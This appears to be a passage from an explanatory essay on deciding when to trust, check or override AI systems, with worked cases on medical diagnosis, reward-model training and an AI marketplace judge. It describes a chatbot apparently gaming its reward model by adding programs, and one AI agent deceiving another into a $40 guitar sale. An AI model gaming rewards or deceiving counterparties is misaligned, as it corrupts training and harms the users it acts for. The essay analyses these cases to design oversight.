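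Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that last assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. Methods that hand over cases when an AI is unsure tended to hand over a much larger share of the rarer class than of the common one. The researchers then gave 226 people galaxies that an AI had handed over and asked them to label each one smooth or non-smooth. People who received mostly one kind became less accurate on that kind, perhaps because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. The students looking for cancerous cells made the opposite mistake and missed the rare kind, possibly because the researchers had told them how rare it was.

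Either effect could change the decision. With a rare error costing 100 units, handing over flagged cases stops being cheaper than the human-only policy if the human's accuracy on flagged rare cases falls from 85% to below about 75%. If the human missed 51.1% of them, as the students did, the total cost would be 2,980, slightly worse than using the AI alone. (Experts should do better than students, and a human who decided every case would see rare ones even less often.)

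A hospital can also keep the AI's answers and have people check them. At the same factor of 100, a perfect check is worth about 4.4 units on a flagged case and only 0.05 on an unflagged one, so most checking should go to flagged cases. But the hospital should also check some unflagged cases at random, or it will never discover what the detector misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for an American food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 27 reached it when they added ordinary review.

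A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### A medical advisor with a strange patient

A man arrives at a small hospital with severe stomach pain, weak arms and reddish urine. His scans look normal. The AI advisor suggests acute porphyria, a rare disorder in which substances used to make part of haemoglobin build up in the body. The doctor on duty has never seen a case and suspects a bowel problem.

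Neither of them has a useful record here, but the disease is regular enough to test for. During an attack, one of these substances rises sharply in the urine, so the doctor should check the suggestion.

Suppose the suggestion has a 20% chance of being right. Failing to treat the disease does 100 units of harm, and treating someone who doesn't have it does 5. Waiting for the test does 2 units of harm if the patient has the disease and none otherwise. The test is right 99% of the time whether or not he has it.

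| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the suggestion | 20 |
| Treat immediately | 4 |
| Test first, then treat if positive | 0.6 |

Ignoring the AI's suggestion is the worst option, even though the suggestion is probably wrong. Testing first is best unless waiting does more than about 19 units of harm. If the man starts having trouble breathing, the doctor may have to treat him before the test result arrives.

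In the meantime, the doctor can phone a specialist and stop any drugs known to provoke attacks that the patient can safely do without. These steps do little harm if the AI is wrong. The doctor should also compare the facts in the AI's answer with the patient's chart. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI, in which cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up statements in 6.5% of its responses. Some of these statements described features that weren't on the patient's scan. The cardiologists usually noticed the errors, and the AI corrected itself when they asked about them.

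A clearly positive test would justify accepting the diagnosis, and a negative one taken during the attack would be a good reason to look for another. If the laboratory calls to say it mixed up two patients' samples, the doctor has learned something important that the AI didn't know. The next step is to correct the record and ask the AI again, because its suggestion may have depended on the wrong patient's results.

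### A reward model and a new kind of output

A developer is training a chatbot to answer science questions, using a reward model trained on people's ratings of written explanations. Halfway through training, the chatbot starts adding small programs that simulate the problem, and the reward model gives these answers its highest scores. The answers may be better, or the reward model may be overrating anything that contains a program.

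Pausing training would do little harm, since no patient is waiting. The developer can also collect more cases easily, because the chatbot can write thousands of these answers in an afternoon. Accepting the scores without checking them would therefore be hard to justify.

As a quick test, the developer could add an irrelevant program to each of 50 poor explanations and score them again. If the scores rise, the developer should override the reward model and leave such answers out of training until the model is fixed. If they don't, that flaw is less likely, but the programs could still be wrong in ways the reward model doesn't detect.

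Human raters could take over, but they may be impressed by programs too, particularly if they can't read code. Where the correct answers are known, running the programs and comparing the results with those answers would be a better check. For the remaining questions, the developer could pay experts to examine 60 of the highest-scoring answers. If the experts found no bad ones, the developer could use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate among such answers is below about 5%.

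These answers may be only 1% of the chatbot's output now, but training will make them more common, so the developer should judge that failure rate as if every answer were of the new kind.

The developer could also continue training in a way that is easy to reverse. It would first save a copy of the chatbot, then temporarily cap the score of any answer with a program at the score of the best written explanation for the same question. Training would then not reward the chatbot for switching to programs. The drawback is that the chatbot would learn more slowly if programs really are an improvement. Good results from the experts would be a reason to remove the cap.

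### An AI judge and a dispute without precedent

On a hypothetical online marketplace, AI agents buy and sell things for their users. One seller's agent sells a valuable guitar for $40 after the buyer's agent persuades it that the guitar is a cheap copy. The seller wants to cancel the sale, but the marketplace's AI judge rules for the buyer. The judge has decided a million refund requests, but none where one AI agent misled another.

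In this case, no later outcome will show whether the ruling was right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, points out that the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. A human arbitrator would have no precedent either, so nobody can say whether the human or the AI is more accurate on such disputes. The choice between them has to depend on other considerations, such as whether the parties can question the decision-maker and whether they regard the process as fair. Many people would find it easier to accept losing to a person who had listened to them.

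The marketplace can still check parts of the ruling. It can read the agents' messages to see whether the buyer's agent lied, and confirm that the AI judge cited real rules and interpreted them correctly. It can also resubmit the dispute with the arguments in a different order, or with the buyer's and seller's names swapped. If the ruling changes, the marketplace should hand the case over. If it stays the same, it doesn't depend on those details, though it might still be unfair.

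Waiting does little harm if the guitar hasn't been shipped, because the marketplace can hold both the guitar and the $40. The marketplace could reasonably accept the AI's ruling in a dispute over a phone case if the parties can appeal to a person for free. But if it will apply this ruling to every later sale between AI agents, a mistake could affect thousands of people. That is a good reason to hand the first few disputes to a person, even if the AI judge seems as capable as an arbitrator.

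The arbitrator should write a decision before reading the AI's, and the marketplace should not treat the outcome as binding on later cases until it has seen more of them. If both parties had already agreed that any sale based on a false description is void, the case is much more ordinary, and the AI judge could probably apply that rule. If the seller can prove that she cancelled her agent's permission to sell the day before the sale, and the AI judge never received that message, the arbitrator should override the ruling.
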